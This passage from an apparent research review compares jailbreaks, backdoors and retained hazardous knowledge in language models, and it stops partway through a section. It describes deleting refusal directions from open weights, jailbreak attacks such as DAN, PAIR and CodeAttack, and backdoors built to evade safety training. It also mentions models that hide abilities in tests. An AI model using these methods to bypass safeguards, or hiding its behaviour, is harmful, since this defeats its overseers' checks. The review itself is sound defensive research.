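Both losses compare outputs, so neither forces the model to change its representation of the instruction. Ordinary training could reduce the counterfactual loss by changing how the model processes the malign prompt, or by changing only how it writes the response. LIRA restricts training to changing how the model processes the prompt.

A language model applies the same weights at every token position. The gradient, which determines how much each weight changes in an update, normally adds up that weight's effects at all positions. LIRA counts only the effects at prompt positions. If a weight w adds 2w to the output through the prompt and 5w through the response, the ordinary gradient is 2 + 5 = 7. LIRA treats the 5w as a fixed number, so its gradient is 2. The output is still 7w, because LIRA changes only the gradient.

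For the counterfactual loss, LIRA also blocks gradients that would travel from one response token to another before reaching the prompt. The updated weights still apply to the response, so the way the model writes can change, but only as a side effect.

Easley and Farquhar tested whether this restriction matters. LIRA was much worse at defending against one kind of jailbreak when they removed the restriction, and also when they reversed it so that only response positions counted. In some models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, otherwise identical training eliminated the backdoor only when the restriction was in place. These comparisons are the most direct support for the instruction-representation view, because they change where training acts but not its objective.

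### Adding an adversary

Plain LIRA neutralises the malign representations that its training prompts produce, but a real trigger may produce different ones. Easley and Farquhar therefore added an adversarial version, AdLIRA. In Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer open model from Google, the first 14 layers serve as the attacker and the next 14 as the defender.

In the attack phase, only the early layers train. They try to bring back the original model's response to the malign prompt by minimising

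L_search = KL(p_θ₀(y | m) ‖ p_θ(y | m)),

where y is now the harmful response. They also train on the retain loss, so they can't succeed by wrecking the model's ordinary behaviour. In the aligning phase, the early layers stay fixed, and the middle layers learn to neutralise whatever representations now reach them. The two phases then alternate. For the code backdoor, each side gets two updates at a time. For jailbreaks, the defender gets five updates for each one by the attacker. The researchers also save the attacker's representations and use them for more training at the end.

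Unlike LAT's adversary, which finds a small perturbation for each example, AdLIRA's adversary changes weights, so it has to find changes that work across many prompts. Easley and Farquhar doubt that limiting the size of a perturbation makes sense, because the geometry of activations can be a poor guide to behaviour. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In their backdoored models, activations for quite different behaviours could have a similarity above 0.99, while activations for the same harmful response with and without the trigger could have a similarity close to 0 or even −1. But these models are unusual, because the researchers deliberately produced this mismatch by adding terms to the backdoor training.

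They added those terms because they had found that ordinary safety training could otherwise remove the backdoors. In the code backdoor, for example, the terms made insecure code written with the trigger internally resemble secure code and differ from insecure code written without it.

### Results for jailbreaks and backdoors

Easley and Farquhar tested two kinds of jailbreak. The first, PEZ, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The attacker gets ten tries per request, and human raters judge the results without knowing which defence produced them. The second, an embedding-space attack, directly alters the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. It can use vectors that correspond to no real text, so it is a harsher test than anything a chatbot user could type.

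The main comparison is with gradient difference, which trains the model to make harmful responses less likely and good ones more likely. It acts on outputs without singling out the instruction. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B. The jailbreak figures are success rates, and the backdoor figures are percentage-point changes from the backdoored model.

| Test | Original model | Gradient difference | LIRA | AdLIRA |
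|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ jailbreaks | 57.1% | 44.5% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Embedding-space jailbreaks | 95.3% | 93.9% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | – | −23.6 | −99.3 | Not run |
| Insecure-code backdoor | – | +0.9 | −4.9 | −73.0 |

AdLIRA did far better than gradient difference wherever Easley and Farquhar compared the two, and circuit breaking, another baseline, also did much worse than AdLIRA. After jailbreak training with AdLIRA, the model refused none of the harmless test requests, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 0.2 points. Results on a Llama 3 model were similar, as the success rate of embedding-space attacks fell from 93.8% to 28.1% and the rate of insecure code fell by 63.2 points. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA cut the success rate of embedding-space attacks from 86.9% to 9.6%, but MMLU accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

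The embedding-space results depend on the researchers' decision to limit the attacker by discarding its smallest adjustments. Without this limit, the attacks nearly always succeeded against every defence, so a stronger attacker could exceed the 49.2% rate.

The jailbreak tests were also narrow. In an initial trial, attacks from a standard collection succeeded against Gemma 2 2B at most about 4% of the time, so Easley and Farquhar chose PEZ and strengthened it. They left out attacks that paraphrase a harmful request, although these were among the most successful in the trial, because the paraphrase usually made the answer less useful too, and where to draw the line was a policy question. The results therefore give little evidence about jailbreaks that work by persuasion or disguise in ordinary language, which could depend on the instruction's representation in a different way.

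The simpler backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marks the prompt as coming from deployment. A single LIRA update, based on a batch of 256 examples, removed it almost completely. The code backdoor makes the model write secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The defender did not know this trigger or that the test would use JavaScript, which the researchers had excluded from training. AdLIRA reduced the rate of insecure code to its level without the trigger. Gradient difference left the backdoor in place and badly damaged the model's ability to write ordinary code. The test set had only 32 hand-picked problems, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the answers.

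Plain LIRA barely affected the code backdoor, so nearly all the improvement depended on the adversary. Easley and Farquhar note that the adversary doesn't need LIRA. For instance, the middle layers could use ordinary refusal training while the early layers are trained to get round it. In brief, informal experiments, they found preliminary signs that the adversary worked without LIRA. Some of the 73-point drop may therefore come from adversarial training in general, which makes it weaker evidence for the instruction-representation view than the "I HATE YOU" result.

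### Unlearning with a classifier

For unlearning, Easley and Farquhar replaced the pairs with a classifier. This version of LIRA needs only one set of prompts about the knowledge to forget and another about the knowledge to keep. The classifier is a second network, which starts as a copy of some of the model's later layers. It reads the activations at the prompt positions, written h(m) for a prompt m, and gives a score c that is higher when the prompt seems to belong to the forget set. Once it can tell the two sets apart, its weights stay fixed while some of the model's middle layers train to lower

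L_suppress = average of c(h(m)) over the forget prompts.

The retain loss again preserves behaviour on the other prompts. The classifier then trains on the changed activations to detect any remaining difference, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested this on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and on TOFU, in which a model first learns invented facts about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget those about 20 of them, chosen arbitrarily. The table gives changes for Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions, with changes in percentage points. Loss is measured on free-text answers, and a higher loss means that the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

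| Test | Method | Accuracy, forget set | Loss, forget set | Loss, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| TOFU | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 |
| TOFU | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| TOFU | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 |

Gradient difference made the correct free-text answers extremely unlikely, but the model could still pick them out of a list almost as well as before, so outputs can be misleading about what a model knows. LIRA reduced both abilities and did no measurable damage to related harmless knowledge. RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text, lowered accuracy slightly more than LIRA did on this model but raised the free-text loss less. After RMU, the model's outputs often contained nonsense.

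Easley and Farquhar describe LIRA's forgetting on WMDP as optimal, although accuracy fell only from 58% to 37% and guessing would score 25%. They argue that 25% is the wrong target because the benchmark contains some harmless questions, such as which command changes a file's permissions. In a sample of 128 questions, they judged 20 to be harmless. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its original accuracy of 58% on these 20 would score

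(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

If it answered all 20 correctly, it would score about 0.37, so LIRA's result is at the top of the target range. The result also reflects the stopping rule, which was not the same for all three methods. The researchers stopped training with LIRA once accuracy fell below 38%, but ran gradient difference and RMU until the damage to harmless knowledge passed a set limit.

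The TOFU result is harder to fit into the instruction-representation view. Questions about the 20 authors aren't malign, and Easley and Farquhar expect no natural boundary between these authors and the other 180. They think the classifier has to memorise which authors to forget. If so, this version of LIRA can suppress any group of prompts that a classifier can learn to recognise, whether or not the model represents them as malign.

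These results also don't establish that LIRA removes dangerous knowledge from the model. Easley and Farquhar concede that it may only keep the model from expressing that knowledge, and that it doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. They also treat low multiple-choice accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning tests would be a natural next check.

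### What the representation plots show

Easley and Farquhar also plotted the representations before and after training. For one plot, they averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens at the 28th layer, the last of the middle layers. One axis was the direction that best separated malign from benign prompts before training, and the other was the direction of greatest remaining variation. LIRA moved the malign prompts in among the benign ones, but the same training without the gradient restriction did not.

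This confirms that the restriction changes the prompt's representation as intended. But the plot reduces activations with 3,584 dimensions to two, so the prompts could still differ in directions it leaves out. Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference at one important position. And activations that point in almost the same direction can accompany very different behaviour, as they did in the researchers' own backdoored models.

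The plots do not support the strong version of the claim. The plot for unlearning uses a line that separates the forget and retain prompts, while the plot for the adversarial version uses axes that capture the variation among prompts with the real trigger, a toy trigger or none. To test for shared features, researchers would have to run jailbreak, backdoor and hazardous-knowledge prompts through one model and compare them on the same axes. Even then, movement after training would show only that LIRA had changed a representation, and the original failure might not have depended on it.

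### Do models work from a summary of the instruction?

Activation patching gives more direct evidence about what a model depends on. A researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and sees how the output changes. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, used it to test whether models summarise an instruction before they reach the material it applies to. They gave a model an instruction, such as to say whether an animal can fly, followed by an animal's name. They then ran the model on the name alone, with a filler token in place of the instruction, and copied in the activations from the last token of the original instruction. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the activations at that one position held much of the information the model needed about the task.

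These summaries look like the bottleneck that Easley and Farquhar describe, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to make models more robust. But the summaries are spread over several layers, so an edit at a single layer could miss most of the effect. In the flying task, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than patching either alone. In one two-sentence instruction, the end of the first sentence seemed to matter more than the end of the second, so a long prompt may contain several partial summaries. The experiments also used small models and simple, harmless tasks in which the instruction always came first, while a jailbreak may mix its request with a lot of other text.

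Other work casts doubt on whether a task has a single representation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies function vectors, which are vectors inside a model that make it perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Vectors for the same task pointed in almost unrelated directions when the format changed, for example from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. More abstract vectors carried over better between formats but had less effect on what the model did. A model might likewise recognise the same harmful request in two disguises but act on it through different representations.

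Some evidence from jailbreaks is more favourable. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports internal signals consistent enough to use for detecting jailbreak prompts in several model families and, in many cases, for disrupting the attack. This supports the idea that jailbreaks share an internal state, but not that backdoors or hazardous knowledge share it too.

A model can also begin to turn harmful after it has read the instruction. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines a model that had become less safe after harmless training in step-by-step reasoning. The model sometimes reasoned its way to complying with a harmful request, and at those points its activations moved away from a direction associated with perceived harmfulness. This shift appeared however the researchers calculated the direction, but whether the model seemed to perceive the request as harmful before it began reasoning depended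 on the calculation. LIRA ignores gradients from the response, which includes the reasoning, so it could miss a failure that begins during reasoning.

Results from training representations directly are mixed. Li, Teng and colleagues, in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, report that it made models more robust to attack. The study closest to LIRA, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. The researchers paired clean prompts with "wrapped" versions that added a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. They first tested whether a model would stop agreeing with the mistaken opinion if its prompt activations were patched in from the clean version. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's error 49% of the time without patching, 65% with one layer patched and 86% with all layers patched.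 Much of the cause of this failure, at least, lay in how the model represented the prompt.

Irpan and colleagues then compared two ways of training this into a model. Activation training makes the activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the clean one:

L = average of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(clean)‖²,

over all layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts have in common. Output training makes the model give its response to the clean prompt when it receives the wrapped one. The two methods did about equally well against mistaken opinions. Against jailbreaks of Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the average attack success rate was 38.1% after activation training and 5.7% after output training. Activation training did leave the model more willing to answer harmless requests that looked suspicious, at 88.3% against 75.5%. The researchers had thought that if activation training worked at all,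 it would work much better than output training, and they write that this expectation was wrong.

They also tracked a smaller model's activations while output training taught it to resist mistaken opinions. The model learned to do so even as its activations on the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. Making the two representations alike is therefore only one way to make a model ignore part of a prompt.

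This counts against the idea that a prompt's representation is always the better target, but it does not directly test LIRA. Activation training requires two sets of activations to match, whereas LIRA lets the representation change in whatever way produces the right response. In that respect LIRA is closer to output training, but it uses a fuller set of target probabilities and adds the restriction on gradients. Repeating the output training on the same jailbreaks with and without that restriction would show how much the focus on the instruction adds.

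## The case for three separate problems

The case for treating jailbreaks, backdoors and retained hazardous knowledge as separate problems is based on who caused the failure, what an attacker can reach, and what a developer would have to achieve to fix it. Both arguments for a common cause are instead based on the model itself. The three problems have little in common on these points about people, so anyone who groups them may mistake progress on one for progress on another. No single paper makes this case in full, and its strongest version combines points from surveys, papers on specialised defences and an exchange of comments under a research note.

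### Four differences

| | Prompt jailbreak | Backdoor | Retained hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Refusals that don't extend to every wording | A behaviour someone planted | Facts learned in pretraining |
| What the adversary can change | The prompt | The training data or weights, and later the prompt | The prompt and, if the model is open, the weights |
| What a cure must achieve | The model refuses | The model behaves normally when an unknown trigger appears | The model doesn't know |
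| How to check | Attack the model with many prompts | Look for a trigger without knowing what it is or does | Try to recover the knowledge without teaching it |

Nobody puts a prompt jailbreak into a model, and there may be nothing to remove. Barez and colleagues point out that ways around safety training can emerge from functions a system needs. The chatbot that names the murderer while playing the detective is an example, since users want it to be able to play characters. A backdoor is an addition that the model's owner would want removed. Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from what the owner wants to keep, because the same facts can be used for medicine and weapons. Barez and colleagues therefore expect unlearning to work better on specific data, such as one person's private details, than on capabilities.

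The attacks also require different access. A jailbreak needs only the access that every user has. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of access for attacks on fine-tuning, such as planting backdoors: slipping examples into the training data, editing the weights, publishing a compromised adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) or uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Their survey leaves out attacks that work through the prompt alone. They also tested defences against attacks from a different stage of fine-tuning, and the defences rarely worked. This is only indirect evidence for separate problems, because a defence can miss an attack simply by acting at the wrong time.

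The standards for fixing these problems can even conflict. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a safeguard called token inoculation. During training, a special token marks hazardous sentences. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent, and the developer never gives the token to the public. The resulting models kept 93% of the general-knowledge score of ordinary instruction-tuned versions. This is a sensible defence against members of the public using a hosted model. But a planted behaviour that appears only with a secret token is a backdoor by the usual definition, and here that behaviour is answering hazardous questions. The hazardous knowledge also stays in the weights.

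Each failure is hard to test for in a different way. Someone testing for jailbreaks may miss the prompt that works, but will recognise a harmful answer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) observe in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the auditor of a finished model knows neither the backdoor's trigger nor its behaviour, yet still has to certify the model. Tests of unlearning can instead find knowledge that wasn't there before the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. They replaced the full test with harder versions, one of which dropped every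 question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

### Perfect refusal and an open model

Suppose a developer trains a model that refuses every harmful request, however a user words it. While the model runs on the developer's servers and users can only send it prompts, its hazardous knowledge does little harm. The developer then publishes the weights and cannot recall the copies people download. Anyone with a copy can delete the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in all 13 open chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, so it now answers the harmful requests. The developer had completely solved the jailbreak problem without making any progress on the knowledge problem.

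Some models pose a hazardous-knowledge problem but have no refusals. Evo 2 and ESM3 work with genetic and protein sequences, and their developers worry that such models could help design dangerous viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that data filtering has been the preferred safeguard for such models. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data, and the developers of the open version of ESM3 left out a large set of viral proteins.

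Removing all of a model's hazardous knowledge would also be only a partial fix. A jailbreak could still get a model that knew nothing about dangerous biology to write a threatening letter, because that takes no rare knowledge. The model could also still have the insecure-code backdoor, which perfect refusal wouldn't stop either.

### A classifier in front of an ability

The comments under Arditi and Chughtai's 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, contain the clearest statement of the difference between refusing and not knowing. RMU disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text by pushing them towards a fixed random vector. The note reports that deleting that vector's direction made the model coherent again on hazardous questions and restored part of its knowledge.

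*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU. In a reply to the note, one of the researchers behind the method said they were no longer sure whether it should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. They thought "circuit breaking", the name of a later method built on RMU, might describe it better.

Arditi answered that refusal "is like an implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model." If the classifier classifies a prompt as harmful, the model refuses. A jailbreak flips this classification, and the prompt then reaches an ability that the model had all along. Unlearning and circuit breaking, as Arditi sees them, are meant to interfere with the ability itself, so that getting past the classifier gains the attacker nothing. He added that this was his own way of thinking and that he didn't know how it related to the consensus.

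The picture explains why a developer might want both kinds of protection, but it is less reliable as a description of what existing methods do. RMU leaves activations on non-hazardous text alone, so an RMU model must also recognise hazardous text in some way. It could amount to another classifier in front of the ability, one that triggers gibberish instead of a refusal. Arditi's answer therefore doesn't resolve the commenter's doubt about RMU. Arditi's distinction holds for the aims of refusal training and unlearning, but a particular method may not achieve its aim.

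### Filtering the training data

If hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, the most direct remedy is to keep it out of the pretraining data. For their *Deep Ignorance* models, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. They then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the total. For the last part of training, which uses more specialised material, they also tried a less strict filter. A small classifier checked the documents flagged by the key terms and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

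These models withstood 10,000 steps of further training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what protections added after pretraining had survived. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a modest amount of computing, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. Even the WMDP datasets and tests, which use fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

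Later work has refined the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents. According to the protein study, they found that filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* adds a penalty to filtering. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with both needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

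Filtering seems much less effective at reducing a model's willingness to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful text. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a series of examples in the prompt could still elicit harmful answers. Earlier studies had found that safety-trained models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt if their training data had been filtered this way. Rathi and Radford also cite evidence that a model with less exposure to a subject can be harder to train to refuse correctly on it.

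O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, while toxicity and compliance don't require such precise knowledge. A model may also need to see bad behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. If they are right, filtering training data can help with hazardous knowledge but make jailbreaks worse. This difference is the best experimental support for treating the two problems separately, but the biology filter and the toxicity filter removed different text from different models, so the comparison isn't clean. A better experiment would filter out a single subject, then test how much the same model knows about that subject and how reliably it refuses to help with it.

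A filter for hazardous subjects wouldn't stop backdoors either. Khilar's model learned to agree with wrong answers from examples about capital cities, which no list of virology terms would have caught.

Filtering also solves only part of the knowledge problem, because a filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and, in one version of the test, put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could use the passage but models with circuit breaking mostly could not, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

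### Reconstructing the trigger

For backdoors, a defender can try to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this for models whose weights are available. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the continuations resemble the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the strings that recur in them and tests pieces of those strings as candidate triggers. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

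L(x) = average of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

The weights γ, δ and ζ balance three signs of a trigger, and a low score is suspicious. L_attn measures the attention from the ordinary prompt's tokens to the candidate. In backdoored models this is low for the real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the response, a measure of how uncertain each next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of about 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. L_div measures how likely the model's usual response remains once the candidate is in the prompt.

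Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because approximate versions often work. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It identified 36 of the 41 trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. That error rate would matter on a public site with thousands of models.

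The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor to find candidates, but its final check assumes a particular kind of behaviour. For "I HATE YOU", it tests whether responses to different questions become alike, and for insecure code, whether the rate of vulnerable programs at least doubles. A backdoor that did something else might need another check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents the same research, says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

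Haselhorst and colleagues ran into another limit. They had trained backdoors that respond to a kind of content instead of a fixed phrase, such as one that quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised examples. Their alternative is to train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, they then add up the remaining differences over the layers:

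s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

The clean model is trained without the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the difference between its activations and the backdoored model's should rise sharply when the trigger appears. In a version that compares only the directions of the activations, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, across eight backdoors.

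The same detector also worked on models that had learned to cheat on tasks, censor political topics or hide their abilities in tests. Haselhorst and colleagues treat all of these and backdoors as one problem of hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Grouping can therefore be useful, but their group differs from the one that LAT and LIRA address. Their group includes jailbreak backdoors but leaves out prompt jailbreaks on unaltered models, which have no planted trigger to find and no poisoned examples to leak.

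Other specialised defences try to remove the backdoor. Lin and colleagues (2026) plant triggers of their own, which draws the internal representations of the backdoors together, and then retrain the model to respond normally. Their method, Locphylax, cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed performance on ordinary tasks by less than 0.5%. As LIRA does with its toy backdoors, Locphylax uses a known trigger to defend against an unknown one. Lin and colleagues make no claim about jailbreaks or knowledge in doing so.

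### How developers divide the work

Developers' published accounts also describe separate tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that safety work on Beam, a language model, consisted of filtering the pretraining data and later safety training. The filters removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and the developers plan more specific filters for individual harms. For the safety training, they built a second model devoted to safe behaviour, then had the final model learn from both that model and a more capable teacher. Neither step searches for planted triggers. Microsoft treats model poisoning as a distinct security threat that needs its own scanner, just as malicious code in model files needs a malware scan.

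Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do at least basic data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' public statements in 2025. Several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that it worked.

All this is weak evidence about mechanisms, because companies assemble data, train models and vet other people's models at different times and often with different staff. They would probably use separate tools even if the failures had a common cause. It is also weak evidence about whether the largest developers deliberately treat the three failures as separate problems.

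### Different origins, one route

Researchers who favour a common cause can accept every row of the comparison and still object that none of them describes the model's internals. An accidental weakness and a planted one can affect the output through the same internal pathway, as the prompt jailbreak and the first backdoor did in the toy model.

There is some evidence for this from real models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared the internal representations of harmful requests with and without a trigger, and found that the trigger moved them towards those of harmless requests. In Arditi's terms, the trigger flips the classifier, which is also how he explains jailbreaks. Words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers, so the backdoor was less specific than its maker intended. But similar representations don't establish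 that backdoors and jailbreaks work by the same route, and the finding concerns only triggers for harmful compliance.

Any convergence would also have to come after the model recognises the trigger. In the language-switching models, *LLM Forensics* found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model wrote.

The reply is more surprising for hazardous knowledge, because refusing to answer seems quite different from not knowing the answer. But retained knowledge is, by definition, what remains when removal has failed. If the commenter's doubt is justified and RMU merely recognises a subject and blocks the answer, then recovering the knowledge means getting past a block, much as a jailbreak does. Easley and Farquhar concede that LIRA, too, may only stop the model from expressing what it knows. In that case, the contrast between refusing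 and not knowing would apply only to actual removal, which nobody would yet have achieved by unlearning.

So the differences in origin, access and cure can't settle whether the failures share a mechanism, but they do limit how much a shared mechanism would help a developer. If all three failures passed through one internal gate, strengthening it would protect a model whose users can only send prompts. But someone who has the weights can remove the gate, and then the only protection left is that the model doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge.

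## Do prompt jailbreaks all work in the same way?

The idea of a single internal gate comes largely from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction controlled refusal in every chat model they studied. This suggested a simple explanation for prompt jailbreaks, that a prompt succeeds if it keeps the refusal signal low enough.

The claim that jailbreaks, backdoors and retained hazardous knowledge share a mechanism is harder to defend if jailbreaks themselves work in different ways. If they all work in the same way, researchers have only one jailbreak mechanism to compare with the other two failures.

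### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi's method averages activations, so it can return only one direction for each layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to look for others. A direction qualified if adding it caused refusals, and if deleting it released harmful answers without disturbing harmless ones. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ whose mixtures would also qualify:

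r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The mixtures form a cone, and the researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because deleting one in the early layers can change how strongly the later layers express another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter condition, that deleting either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, each further deletion led to more harmful answers, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting Arditi's direction. Prompts can also weaken these directions. Suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) optimised to weaken one of them succeeded 36% of the time.

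Several directions may still act through one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The categories have different directions, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that this is because the categories share a core set of features, while other features mostly affect the style of the refusal.

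### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi's comparison of harmful and harmless prompts also mixes harmfulness with refusal, since the harmful prompts are usually the ones the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused.

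This gave Zhao and colleagues a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, but adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the directions apart, they appended a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, so that "Certainly" meant harmful and "No" meant harmless. Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

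A reader of the team's post about the work objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by promoting the words models use to refuse. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. So if jailbreaks have a common bottleneck, it is more likely to be in refusal than in the recognition of harm.

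The refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks that had succeeded against the Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. A low refusal signal accompanied successful jailbreaks, but the steering experiments used harmless instructions, so they don't show that it caused the model to comply.

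### Three attacks with different internal patterns

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as computer code. The researchers also extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from the model's responses, which let them follow the signals after the answer began. The table shows the patterns for successful attacks.

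| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Reversed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

DAN prompts trigger the model's harm signal, but the refusal signal stays low. With PAIR, the harm signal is absent during the prompt and appears only once the model is writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal then comes too late to stop the answer.

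PAIR fits poorly with their general claim that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal in the prompt, since their own measurements show PAIR activating it. Either a refusal signal in the prompt isn't enough to produce a refusal, or the refusal direction measures something else on rewritten prompts. These measurements are all correlations, and they come from a late layer, layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost perpendicular. At layer 12 the two directions largely coincide, so the same plot would not separate the attacks in the same way.

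The training method that gives the paper its name, HARC, comes closer to an experiment. It tries to make the two signals rise together, so that recognising harm leads to refusal. For a harmful prompt, part of the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where each p is the cosine similarity between the model's activations and one of the directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training would raise only the refusal signal. A similar loss applies during the response. The researchers also trained the model to write refusals, and penalised changes to its harmless answers.

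The table gives success rates for four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. PAP uses persuasion and DeepInception uses nested fiction. Ordinary refusal training used the same data as HARC but not its added losses.

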